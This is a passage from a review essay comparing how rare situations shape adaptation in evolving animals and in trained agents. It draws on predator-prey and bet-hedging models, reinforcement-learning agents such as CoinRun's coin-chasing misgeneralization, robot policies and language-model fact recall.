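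Genes with several functions decay more slowly. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, modelled traits that contribute to both a rare condition and a common one. Selection in the common condition also removes some of the mutations that would be harmful in the rare one. In simulated populations of 1,000 that went fifty generations without the rare condition, fitness in that condition fell quickly when it depended on separate traits, and more slowly the more its traits overlapped with those used in the common condition.

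With their simulation settings, Wang and DuBose's formula gives an average fitness in the rare condition of 0.71 for a trait used only in that condition and 0.97 for a trait used equally in both. Part of that difference arises because the model also gives a shared trait less weight in the rare condition. Even without selection in the common condition, average fitness for the shared trait would be 0.89. The overlap may also disappear over time. When the simulated genes could evolve separate effects in the two conditions, they readily did so during long periods without the rare condition, and fitness in that condition decayed faster.

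### Rare enemies

Encounters with predators can also be rare, but selection on prey should be much stronger because an encounter may kill them. Dawkins and Krebs used this reasoning in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) to explain why prey might stay ahead of their predators. A rabbit that loses a race against a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses dinner. According to this "life-dinner principle", selection should improve rabbits faster than foxes.

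Richard Dawkins described the rare-enemy principle in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An anglerfish dangles a worm-like lure and swallows small fish that come to eat it. Death harms the small fish far more than a missed meal harms the anglerfish. Small fish keep approaching because most of them never meet an anglerfish, whereas every anglerfish descends from a long line of successful ones. If one worm-like object in 10,000 were a lure, a fish that avoided them all would give up 9,999 meals to escape one death. Part of the problem is therefore that avoiding lures conflicts with a feeding habit that remains useful because anglerfish are rare.

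More than forty years later, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the two principles into one model. Each predator attacks at a rate a and succeeds with probability p. Prey die from predation and from unrelated causes such as disease. Predators die from unrelated causes and also from starvation, which becomes more likely as their hunting success falls. McLean and colleagues measured selection by how much a small change in p would lengthen an individual's life, relative to the average lifespan. For both species, their formulas can be rearranged into the same form:

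strength of selection = (1/p) × (deaths due to success or failure in the hunt / all deaths)

Hunts cause deaths in both species, because predators kill prey and starve when they catch too little. Selection is stronger on the species in which these deaths make up a larger share of all deaths.

Suppose that each predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of its attacks succeed, and other causes kill both species at a per-capita rate of 1. If there are as many predators as prey, predation causes a third of prey deaths. If there are 100 prey for each predator, predation causes only 0.5% of them. Selection is then stronger on the predators if starvation causes more than 0.5% of their deaths. If prey die only from predation and predators die only from starvation, selection is equally strong on both species, no matter how many missed meals a predator can survive.

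In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speed evolve in both species, with the faster animal winning each encounter. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators ended up faster, and in some cases nearly every attack succeeded. Otherwise the prey ended up faster, but never so fast that almost every attack failed, because predators that seldom eat are under strong selection to get faster.

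Falling behind also weakened selection on the slower species. When foxes are much faster than rabbits, a slightly faster rabbit still gets caught, so the rabbits that live longest are the ones foxes happen not to find. In this model, a gap of three standard deviations in speed reduces the effect of a small improvement to about a tenth of what it would be if the species were evenly matched.

These models assume that speed has no drawbacks, that population sizes stay constant and that predators choose their prey at random. The result would change if foxes picked out old or sick rabbits. McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which feeding traits evolved faster than defences, which a simple version of the life-dinner principle would not predict.

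An animal's own defences can also make an enemy rarer. Dawkins and Krebs discuss why the birds that cuckoos parasitize are so good at recognizing cuckoo eggs but so bad at recognizing cuckoo chicks. Suppose that cuckoos lay in 5% of a host species' nests and the hosts throw out 90% of the cuckoo eggs. Cuckoo chicks then hatch in only 0.5% of nests, so the hosts' skill with eggs has removed nine-tenths of the selection for recognizing chicks. Planqué, Franks and Britton (2002) showed in *Rare enemies and rare friends* that an early defence can even make a later, otherwise valuable one harmful. For example, if a bird that tries to recognize cuckoo chicks occasionally throws out one of its own, the harm from these mistakes may outweigh the benefit of catching the few cuckoos that hatch.

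If this reasoning is right, hosts should learn to reject chicks mainly where they fail to reject eggs. *Ejecting chick cheats* reports that new findings fit this prediction, including those on gerygones, small songbirds that accept cuckoo eggs. In both birds and robots, success in common situations can keep an agent from getting the experience it would need in rarer ones.

### Floods that reach some nests or all of them

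In Van Dyken and Wade's model, it makes little difference whether 5% of individuals need a gene in every generation or all individuals need it in 5% of generations. That holds when the effects are small, but not when the rare event is a disaster.

Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, imagined a bird that nests in reeds beside a river. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, while floods destroy all nests below the water level. For a nest at height z, between 0 and 1, and water at height h, breeding success is

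W = 1 − z if z ≥ h, and 0 if z < h

Suppose that floods come in 5% of years and reach a height of 0.4. A ground nest scores 1 in a dry year and 0 in a flood. A nest at 0.4, just high enough to be safe, scores 0.6 every year. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean favours the ground nest:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

Populations grow by multiplication, however. A lineage that doubles for ten generations and then leaves no offspring is extinct, no matter how good its average was. The geometric mean captures this by multiplying the scores, each raised to the power of its frequency:

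1^0.95 × 0^0.05 = 0

If floods destroy every nest below the water, ground nesters have no long-run future, and the safe nest's 0.6 is better. If a flood reaches only half the nests, the lineage keeps half its young even in a flood year, and its geometric mean is

1^0.95 × 0.5^0.05 ≈ 0.97

| Long-run score | Ground nest | Nest at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean, floods reach every nest | 0 | 0.6 |
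| Geometric mean, floods reach half the nests | 0.97 | 0.6 |

Which nest height does better in the long run depends heavily on how many ground nests survive a flood. Ground nesters raise 1.67 times as many young as safe nesters in a dry year, and this advantage compounds to about 27,000-fold over twenty years, the average time between floods. Safe nesting therefore has the higher geometric mean only if fewer than about one in 27,000 ground nests survive a flood. If floods came every four years on average, safe nesting would have the higher mean as long as each flood destroyed more than about 87% of ground nests.

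A ground nester's failure in a flood also reflects a trade-off, since no nest height is best both in years with floods and in years without them. Selection can favour nesting on the ground even though every flood does ground nesters severe harm. Most training algorithms likewise minimize the arithmetic average of errors, even when one of those errors is one that no agent could survive in the real world.

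### What evolved in the simulations

Haaland and Botero then simulated such birds. Each population began with 5,000 birds that reproduced without mating, with nest heights spread evenly from ground level to the top of the reeds. Offspring inherited their parent's nest height, except that one in a thousand had a mutation, which typically changed the height by about 0.05. A nest could produce up to five young, and the habitat could hold at most 5,000 birds. Haaland and Botero varied how often floods came, what share of nests each flood reached and how many times a bird nested in its life, and they ran every combination 100 times.

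After 2,000 generations, nearly every surviving population nested either on the ground or just above flood level. Ground nesting evolved when floods reached only some of the nests or when birds nested several times, because success elsewhere or at another time could make up for a lost nest. Nesting above flood level evolved when floods were frequent and widespread and birds had few chances to breed.

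Some populations died out because selection had adapted them to dry years. When floods reached every nest but came in only 5% of years, and birds nested once or twice in their lives, a population could last only by nesting high. But during long dry periods, mutants that nested lower took over, and the next floods left too few birds for the population to recover. The strategy with the highest geometric mean fitness has the best long-run prospects, but selection in a dry year acts only on that year's offspring.

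Birds with more than three nesting attempts a season usually had at least one dry attempt, so they evolved to nest on the ground, where a season with several floods could wipe them out. If a bird makes five attempts a season and each has an independent one-in-four chance of being flooded, all five fail about once in a thousand seasons. The ground can therefore look safe for a long time, but a run of 2,000 seasons will probably include at least one in which every attempt fails.

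The researchers next raised the floods' height, reach or frequency by 0.1 and followed the surviving populations for another 200 generations. Populations that nested high coped with more frequent or widespread floods, but many died out when floods rose higher. They had evolved to nest just above the old water level because nesting any higher would have lost more chicks to predators, and they had little variation left in nest height for selection to work on. Ground nesters were unaffected by higher floods, because floods already destroyed every ground nest they reached, but were highly vulnerable to more frequent or widespread ones.

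Populations can survive a dangerous situation better after it becomes more common. Where floods had been very rare and had reached every nest, making them more frequent sharply reduced extinction, because ground-nesting mutants no longer had time to take over between floods.

In a version of the model where flood height varied during the population's history, high nesters evolved to build slightly higher, which gave them a margin of safety but exposed them to more predation. In another version, where adults lived long and floods killed only chicks, both types of nester could persist in one population. Some birds then always nested at a suitable height when conditions changed, and fewer populations died out.

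Haaland and Botero suggest that fast evolution generally hinders adaptation to rare events, because it helps specialists in normal conditions replace cautious types. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) reached a compatible result for environments that change less than once per generation. Fast-evolving populations adapted to whichever environment they were in at the time, while less efficient selection let populations evolve the ability to cope with both. But fast evolution can also help populations survive a change in the floods. Haaland and Botero found that fewer populations died out after such a change if a single mutation could switch a bird from nesting low to nesting high.

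### Bet-hedging

High nesting is an example of bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* defines this as a strategy that raises geometric mean fitness by making results less variable, even if it lowers the arithmetic mean. In conservative bet-hedging, a lineage uses one design that is somewhat worse than the best in most conditions but never disastrous, such as the nest at 0.4. In diversified bet-hedging, a lineage produces several types, each suited to different conditions, as when desert plants produce seeds that germinate in different years.

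Diversification can do much better than caution. Suppose that a single genotype could place a fraction x of its nests at 0.4 and the rest on the ground, and that floods reach every nest in 5% of years. Its long-run score would be

(1 − 0.4x)^0.95 × (0.6x)^0.05

This is highest, at about 0.84, when one nest in eight is high. The mixture beats both pure strategies because the few high nests save the lineage in a flood, while the ground nests do well in all other years. Haaland and Botero's simulated birds could not evolve this mixture because each inherited a single nest height.

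Yeast may do something similar. When their food changes from glucose to maltose, many cells in a genetically identical population stop growing and don't resume during the experiment. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* modelled this as a division into specialists and found that the best mixture contains at most two types, even when cells could take any form in between.

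Selection favors bet-hedging mainly when a disaster strikes a whole generation at once. Schreiber (2015) explains in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories* that the population geneticist John Gillespie distinguished this from cases where luck differs between individuals of the same generation. If floods hit nests independently, good and bad luck largely cancel out across a big population, and the strength of selection for steadier results is inversely proportional to population size. A larger population does not weaken that selection when good and bad years affect everyone together.

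An event that strikes everyone can therefore shape a population even if it is extremely rare. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) gives approximate conditions under which selection favours bet-hedging by a factor of at least R in a population of size N:

sN > log(R) and θN > √R

Here s is the benefit of bet-hedging when the rare environment occurs, and θ is the chance that this environment occurs in a given generation. In a population of 10,000, selection favours bet-hedging tenfold if s exceeds about 0.0002 and θ is at least about 1 in 3,000.

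Keeping an existing ability through long quiet periods is a separate problem, since mutation can destroy it before the next event. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) examined events that kill every individual without the ability. Provided the population is large enough, it keeps the ability for at least 100 million generations on average if the time needed to lose it in a constant environment is more than 18 times the average interval between events. That time depends mainly on

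1/(m + s/2)

where m is the rate at which mutation destroys the ability and s is now the advantage of being without it. Population size makes surprisingly little difference to it.

Suppose that m is one in 100,000. If keeping the ability does not lower fitness in normal times, this expression equals 100,000 generations. If we take that as a rough estimate of the time to loss, one lethal event every 5,500 generations is enough to preserve the ability. If keeping the ability lowers fitness by only 0.1% in normal times, the estimate drops to about 2,000 generations, and the event has to occur about every 110 generations to preserve it.

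## Controlled experiments with simulated agents

Researchers can count how often simulated agents encountered each kind of situation in training, change that frequency and train again. This is rarely possible with a wild population. The agents are much simpler than animals or current AI models, but the experiments can show which of the theorized mechanisms operate in practice.

### A network that catches falling objects

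Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer (2004), in *May We Have Your Attention*, evolved small neural networks to play a catching game. Two circles fall at different speeds, and the agent slides left and right to meet each as it lands. The faster circle always lands first. The agent's nine distance sensors cover only 30 degrees, so it often can't see both circles at once.

Between the sensors and the two neurons that move the agent lie up to 12 interneurons. The state yᵢ of each neuron changes according to

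τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron reacts, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and Iᵢ is the input from the world, which only sensors receive. The function σ maps neuron j's activity to a value between 0 and 1, and gⱼ and θⱼ adjust that neuron's sensitivity. Because states fade gradually, a network can briefly keep a trace of an object its sensors no longer detect.

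The evolutionary algorithm started with 100 random networks and ran for 9,000 generations. In each generation, it copied the best two networks unchanged and filled the other places with mutated copies of high scorers. A network's score on a trial was 200 minus the distances by which it missed the two objects.

All networks in a generation faced the same 30 trials. When the best network had nearly mastered them, or after 600 generations at the latest, the program replaced the trial on which that network did best with a new one. This happened about 14 times in a run. The researchers chose the starting trials and the first five additions by hand. For each later addition, the program generated random trials until the best network scored below 85% on one of them.

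The best agent, which had ten interneurons, caught both objects in 99% of 100,000 random test trials. But it caught both in only 20% of the trials that Goldenberg and colleagues call "unseen passing", in which the fast object starts farther away than the slow one and overtakes it while the two are too far apart for the agent to see both. The test included 99 of these trials.

The agent failed because it followed the closer object whenever it could no longer keep both in view. The closer object nearly always lands first, but in an unseen passing trial it is the slow one, and the fast object overtakes it out of sight. The agent caught the slow object in 95% of these trials and the fast one in only 25%. To choose correctly, it would have had to compare the objects' speeds instead of their distances.

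Raising the agent's success in these trials from 20% to 99% would have improved its average by

0.00099 × (0.99 − 0.20) = 0.00078

or about 0.08 percentage points. That is 78 more successes in 100,000 trials.

This small gain does not fully explain the failure, because the networks did not evolve on random trials. Once an unseen passing trial entered the set of 30, it would count for a thirtieth of the score, over 30 times its share among random trials. If an agent improved on that trial as much as this one could have, its average would rise by more than two points, enough for selection to act on. More likely, no such trial ever entered the set. Goldenberg and colleagues estimate that the program generated at most 270 random trials in a run, so the expected number of unseen passing trials was below 0.27. By the exposure formula from learning theory, at least three-quarters of runs would have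 had none.

### One extra trial

To test this explanation, Goldenberg and colleagues evolved new agents with one previously unseen passing trial added early in training. On average, these agents did better on unseen passing trials than agents from the standard schedule. The best individual scores came from the standard schedule, which the researchers attribute to its larger number of runs. They had time for only four runs of the new schedule for each number of interneurons, compared with 16 of the standard schedule.

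The result supports the idea that exposure matters, but the experiment changed more than the number of unseen passing trials. The added trial came early, and a hard trial could stay in the set for a long time because the program always removed the best agent's easiest trial. If the added trial stayed for all 9,000 generations, the population attempted it about 900,000 times. The experiment also had no control group given an extra ordinary trial at the same point, so it can't show whether an unseen passing trial was needed or whether any well-chosen hard trial would have helped.

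Training under the standard schedule did not always lead to failure. One agent with only four interneurons caught both objects in 89% of unseen passing trials, and the best agent with two interneurons did so in 68%. The four-interneuron agent therefore had enough capacity and sensory information to handle these trials. However, up to about four of the 16 four-interneuron runs may have included such a trial by chance during training, and Goldenberg and colleagues do not say whether the successful agent's run was one of them.

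That agent caught both objects in 92% of all trials. It did worst when the fast object started directly above it and both objects drifted the same way without crossing, succeeding in 76% of these trials. They made up 0.74% of the total, and the best agent had no trouble with them.

An agent can also fail in common situations. Another four-interneuron agent tended to keep moving in the same direction after its first catch. It caught both objects in 97% of the trials where this was right and in 46% of those where it had to turn back, for an overall rate of 67%. Four other agents of that size had a weaker form of this tendency. Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that the tendency evolves easily with so few neurons. The limits of the network or of the evolutionary search probably mattered more than rarity for these agents.

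### Skewed practice

Chan and colleagues trained a much larger playroom agent on 50 objects by reinforcement learning. In each episode it saw three objects and had to lift the one named in an instruction. They set the Zipfian exponent at 3 for this task, so a single draw produced the most common object 83% of the time and one of the ten rarest about once in 11,000 draws. They also built two other environments with skewed frequencies. In the Labyrinth, the agent practised 30 different tasks, such as tag games and maze searches. In the Gridworld, it had to find a target object on one of 20 maps, with both maps and targets following a Zipfian distribution.

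The table gives the scores of agents trained with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Labyrinth scores are relative to human performance, and the others are success rates.

| Environment | Tested at training frequencies | All situations equally often | Rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Labyrinth, original order | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
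| Labyrinth, reversed order | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

An agent that picked objects at random in the lifting task would score about 0.33, so 0.59 reflects some knowledge of the rare objects. But the test was also harder than training because all three objects came from the ten rarest, a combination that almost never occurred in training. Rare objects in training usually appeared with two common ones, so an agent that knew the common names could have found the target by elimination. The score therefore combines the effects of rarity and an out-of-distribution situation.

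The Gridworld separates rarity from difficulty better. Each map stays the same across episodes, so the agent only has to memorize a route to each target, and the rare maps follow the same design as the common ones. The rare test used the four rarest targets on the four rarest maps, combinations that together made up about one training episode in 18,000.

Tasks in the Labyrinth differ widely in difficulty, and the rare ones might have been the hard ones. Chan and colleagues checked this by training other agents with the frequencies reversed, so that the rarest tasks became the most common. If difficulty alone had caused the gap, these agents should have done better on rare tasks than on common ones. They still scored higher when tested at the frequencies used in training. But the evidence is weak, because scores varied greatly between tasks and the agents did no worse on the six rarest tasks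 than on average across all 30. Those six tasks were also not very rare, since they made up 5% of training.

The most direct control would be an agent trained on every situation equally often. Chan and colleagues state that such training gives substantially better results in rare situations, but their tables list only agents that met some situations more often than others during training. The equal frequencies in the table apply only to testing.

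Chan and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning caused the failure, since an agent that chooses its own actions can make its experience even more skewed. They gave a reinforcement learner and a supervised classifier the same problem, telling which of two objects matched a name. Both scored perfectly when objects appeared as often as they had in training. On the rarest objects, the reinforcement learner scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50. Because the classifier failed too, the skew in the data was enough to produce the failure without reinforcement learning. They add that the reinforcement learner may have made up for its skewed choices by seeing each object from more angles as it moved.

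Several changes to the algorithm helped a little. Prioritized replay stores past experiences and trains more often on those whose outcomes the agent predicted badly. It raised success on rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44 in the playroom's putting task. Self-supervised learning required the agent to also reconstruct what it saw and the instruction it received. This raised success on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66 in the lifting task but did not improve the average over all objects. Replacing the agent's memory with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, did not help. With only three runs per condition, the small differences are uncertain.

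Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, tested a memory that detects unusual states and keeps them for longer. In the 2022 workshop version, Fernandes reported that it beat IMPALA by 20.3% when all maps and objects were equally common and by 50.2% on the rarest fifth. Storing rare experiences better seems to recover some of the performance lost to skewed training, even when rare situations don't occur more often.

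### When most of an agent's time is empty

In these experiments, rare situations were both a small share of exposures and few in number. Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, lowered the share while keeping the expected number constant, and compared an evolutionary algorithm with a gradient-based one.

Their agent meets a series of potential partners and may cooperate with one of them, which ends the episode. With probability p, a partner is willing to cooperate if the agent's investment is high enough; otherwise it refuses whatever the agent does. If the agent invests x and its partner y, the agent receives

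5x + 5y − x²/2

Willing partners invest between 0 and 15, and each accepts only an agent that invests at least as much as it does. The best strategy is to invest 10 and wait for a partner that also invests 10, which gives a payoff of 50. An episode lasts at most 100/p meetings, so the agent can expect up to 100 willing partners per episode whether p is 1 or 0.1. Lowering p only adds meetings with unwilling partners in between.

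Ecoffet and colleagues trained 24 agents with each method for 200,000 episodes. When every partner was willing, the methods did about equally well, with median scores between 45 and 48. When only one in ten was willing, agents trained with the evolutionary algorithm still scored 46.2 on average. Those trained with PPO, a popular gradient method, scored 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. Many of the small networks had learned to accept any partner. They also did worse than the evolved agents in later tests with only willing partners.

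The difference arises because the evolutionary algorithm gives an agent one score for a whole episode, so meetings that bring no reward do not affect that score. PPO learns from every meeting, so when nine in ten give zero reward whatever the agent does, most of its data contains little information about which choices were good.

Differences between the tasks can explain why this result seems to conflict with that of the evolved networks that neglected unseen passing trials. Ecoffet's agents could earn rewards only in the rare events, so doing well in common situations could not make up for failing in the rare ones. Long periods without rewards did not impair the evolutionary algorithm, but it would have been susceptible to a habit that earned high scores in common situations and failed in a rare one. A tenth is also a large share compared with the 0.099% of unseen passing trials.

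### Larger robot policies

All the networks described so far are small by 2026 standards. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, worked with miniVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The model had already learned 90 other tasks. They trained one copy on about 40 human demonstrations of each of ten new tasks, and another on a long-tailed set with five to 46 demonstrations per task.

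| Task | Demonstrations, full set | Demonstrations, long-tailed set | Success, full set | Success, long-tailed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the bowl next to the plate onto it | 46 | 46 | 79% | 57% |
| Put the soup in the basket | 47 | 11 | 69% | 14% |
| Push the plate to the stove | 39 | 9 | 29% | 26% |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 47 | 8 | 52% | 0% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 38 | 5 | 11% | 0% |

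Success fell most on tasks that had lost most of their demonstrations, although it barely fell for pushing the plate, and the wine bottle task was hard even with 38 demonstrations. More surprisingly, success dropped by 22 percentage points on the bowl task at the top of the table, even though that task kept all 46 demonstrations and its share of the training data rose from 11% to 30%. The long-tailed set contained only 154 demonstrations, compared with 435 in the full set. With the full set, the model had probably also been learning from related tasks, two of which involved picking up the same kind of bowl from other places. The smaller total, rather than rarity, may also explain part of the decline on the rare tasks.

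Zhu and colleagues also changed the shares without adding any data. They drew demonstrations of task j with probability

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / Σ nᵢ^q

where nⱼ is the number of demonstrations and a smaller q gives rare tasks more weight. At q = 0.25, the share of the rarest task rises from 3% to 8%. Average success over all ten tasks went from 26.5% to 27.1%, and two milder settings slightly lowered it. Showing a robot the same five demonstrations more often evidently did not teach it much, just as heavier weights could not replace missing pictures in the experiments by Byrd and Lipton.

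Most failures on rare tasks happened before the arm reached the object. Training on the long-tailed set made failure at this stage four times as likely on average, and failure in the rest of the task 1.6 times as likely. To give the model more examples of this stage, the researchers took recordings of the arm approaching common objects, replaced those objects with rare ones and added the results to the training data. They report that this improved performance in simulation and on real robots. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) uses the same long-tailed task set and bases the strength of its correction for each task on the number of demonstrations.

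### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles. The agent's only source of reward was a coin, which always lay against the right-hand wall in training. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin in *CoinRun* will still often bump into it, because the coin may lie on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others in which the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one recorded level, the trained agent repeatedly jumped against the end wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

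Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Raising the share from zero to 2% made the agent pursue the coin much more reliably and eliminated most of the failure. Larger shares helped further. This is a frequency intervention, an experiment that changes only how often a situation occurs in training.

Two per cent is still about 20 times the natural share of unseen passing trials, and would be 2,000 levels in a training set as large as Armstrong's. The problem was probably also easy to fix because an agent that heads for the coin does just as well in ordinary levels. A small fish that avoids every anglerfish lure, by contrast, also misses thousands of real worms.

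The original agent's exact goal is unclear. PPO trains two networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. If the actor had also been aiming for the wall, the agent would have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

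### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a gradually larger region around the corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a few training levels with the coin placed anywhere had been enough. Variety in training may therefore help more when some examples clearly contradict the proxy than when all of them nearly fit it.

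An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even when the proxy doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. The test reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in the corner of the screen.

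In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This may not show a preference for colour over shape, because in many cases the agent may have been unable to see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

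The researchers built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when a green line replaced the red one, many chose the line. Digital images store red, green and blue values in separate channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using only the green channel, where a green line looks the same. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from which colour channel an agent used.

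### Agents that differ only by chance

These 100 agents had the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, a number that determined their initial weights and the mazes they practised on. They all learned to reach the yellow line, but they made different choices when tested on objects that never appeared in training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to solve the task. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of other objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when the lines were pure red, green or blue.

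Most experiments with simulated agents would miss such cases. If one seed in 512 produces a particular behaviour, a study with three runs has about a 0.6% chance of including it, and one with 16 runs has about a 3% chance. A single trained agent that fails in a new situation is weak evidence about the training procedure, because another seed might have produced one that succeeds. The evolved agent's success on unseen passing trials is weak evidence about evolution for the same reason.

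Chance also affects which rules evolve. Lecheval and Mann (2023), in *Smart self-propelled particles*, evolved networks with only 13 adjustable numbers to steer an agent around a square arena. An agent scored points for each new patch it visited, and hitting a wall ended its run. Across 60 separate simulations, evolution produced agents that explored equally well by different rules. They all turned away strongly near a wall, where a mistake could end the run. Farther away, they differed in when they began to turn and whether the wall attracted them.

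These agents had experience of the places where their behaviour differed from one another's, unlike the maze agents faced with a new colour. The average over all agents resembled how real fish avoid tank walls, but it did not describe the rule that any particular agent followed. Lecheval and Mann attribute the variety to weak selection in areas away from the walls, where many ways of moving led to the same score, but they did not test this by varying the strength of selection there.

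## Controlled experiments with language models and weather models

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Researchers can edit that text to change how often a fact, a word or a grammatical pattern appears. Similarly, they can delete storms from the historical record used to train a weather model. Each change usually requires training a new model from scratch, which is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones.

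### Three thousand exposures and no recall

Gu and colleagues invented biographies so that no model could learn the facts in them from other text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, the program shuffled its five sentences and picked new wordings from a set of templates. To test recall, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact match as correct.

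Models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters were trained on a mix of biographies and web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up between 10% and 25% of its training text, and its recall rose steadily only once the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of them at a share of 30% but 80% at a share of 40%. Recall also had a threshold in model size. When the share was fixed, recall stayed near zero as the models got bigger, then jumped above 60%. At smaller shares, it took a bigger model to reach this jump.

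The models with small shares may have had too few exposures to each biography. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained two models for much longer at a share of 20%. The table compares them with the successful run at 40%, whose number of exposures is calculated from the length of its training.

| Parameters | Biographies | Share of training text | Exposures to each biography | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
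| 70 million | 320,000 | 20% | about 3,000 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 20% | about 200 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | about 100 | 80% |

The larger model learned most of the biographies from 100 exposures each but almost nothing from 200, so the number of exposures can't explain the difference. Limited capacity alone doesn't explain the 70-million-parameter model's failure either, because it reached 60% recall when the biographies made up more of its training text.

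The knapsack argument from learning theory explains this. At a share of 20%, web text is the better use of the model's capacity, however long the training lasts. Some of the runs might have succeeded eventually, but as the share fell, the training needed to reach a given recall rose in proportion to 1/share above 40% and exponentially or faster below that.

The biographies together made up 20% of the training text, but each of the 320,000 made up less than a millionth. The experiments also confirmed that discarding some facts can help by making the rest more frequent. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the 1.28 million biographies and left their total share of the text unchanged, recall over the whole collection rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% of them raised it to 40%. Keeping 62.5% made each biography too infrequent, and recall fell back to near zero.

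Rewriting also helped. For a set of real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, again without raising the total share. The number of facts the model learned rose fourfold when these entries amounted to 10% of the original text's length, and twentyfold at 30%.

The same sudden jumps appeared when the rare material was a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. Gu and colleagues also tested the predicted relation between model size and the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact. In their experiment, this frequency was proportional to model size to the power −1.15, compared with a predicted exponent of −1.28. Published models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families showed a roughly similar pattern, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency in the training text. Real text contains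 many kinds of facts, each perhaps with its own threshold, so average recall over thousands of facts may rise smoothly even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

### Facts without their documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that the accuracy of the models of that time rose smoothly with the number of relevant training documents. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts were rough, because only about 60% of the documents in a sample they checked by hand contained relevant information.

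Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so the rare questions weren't more confusing to read. They could still have been harder to memorize, which the human readers didn't have to do.

The researchers then trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on a standard web collection and one on the same collection without the documents for selected questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. Removal made little difference on questions that had originally had only a few, because the first model got most of those wrong too. Removing the documents shrank the collection by about 30% and shortened training accordingly, which made the second model slightly worse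 in general and may account for a little of the drop. The experiment also compares many documents only with none, so it shows that the documents matter but not how many a model needs.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from 2022 models and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rare questions from memory. They considered letting models look up documents more promising.

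### Rare words in familiar grammar

A grammar rule learned from common words may apply equally well to a word that was rare in the model's training data, but nobody can work out one person's birthplace from other people's.

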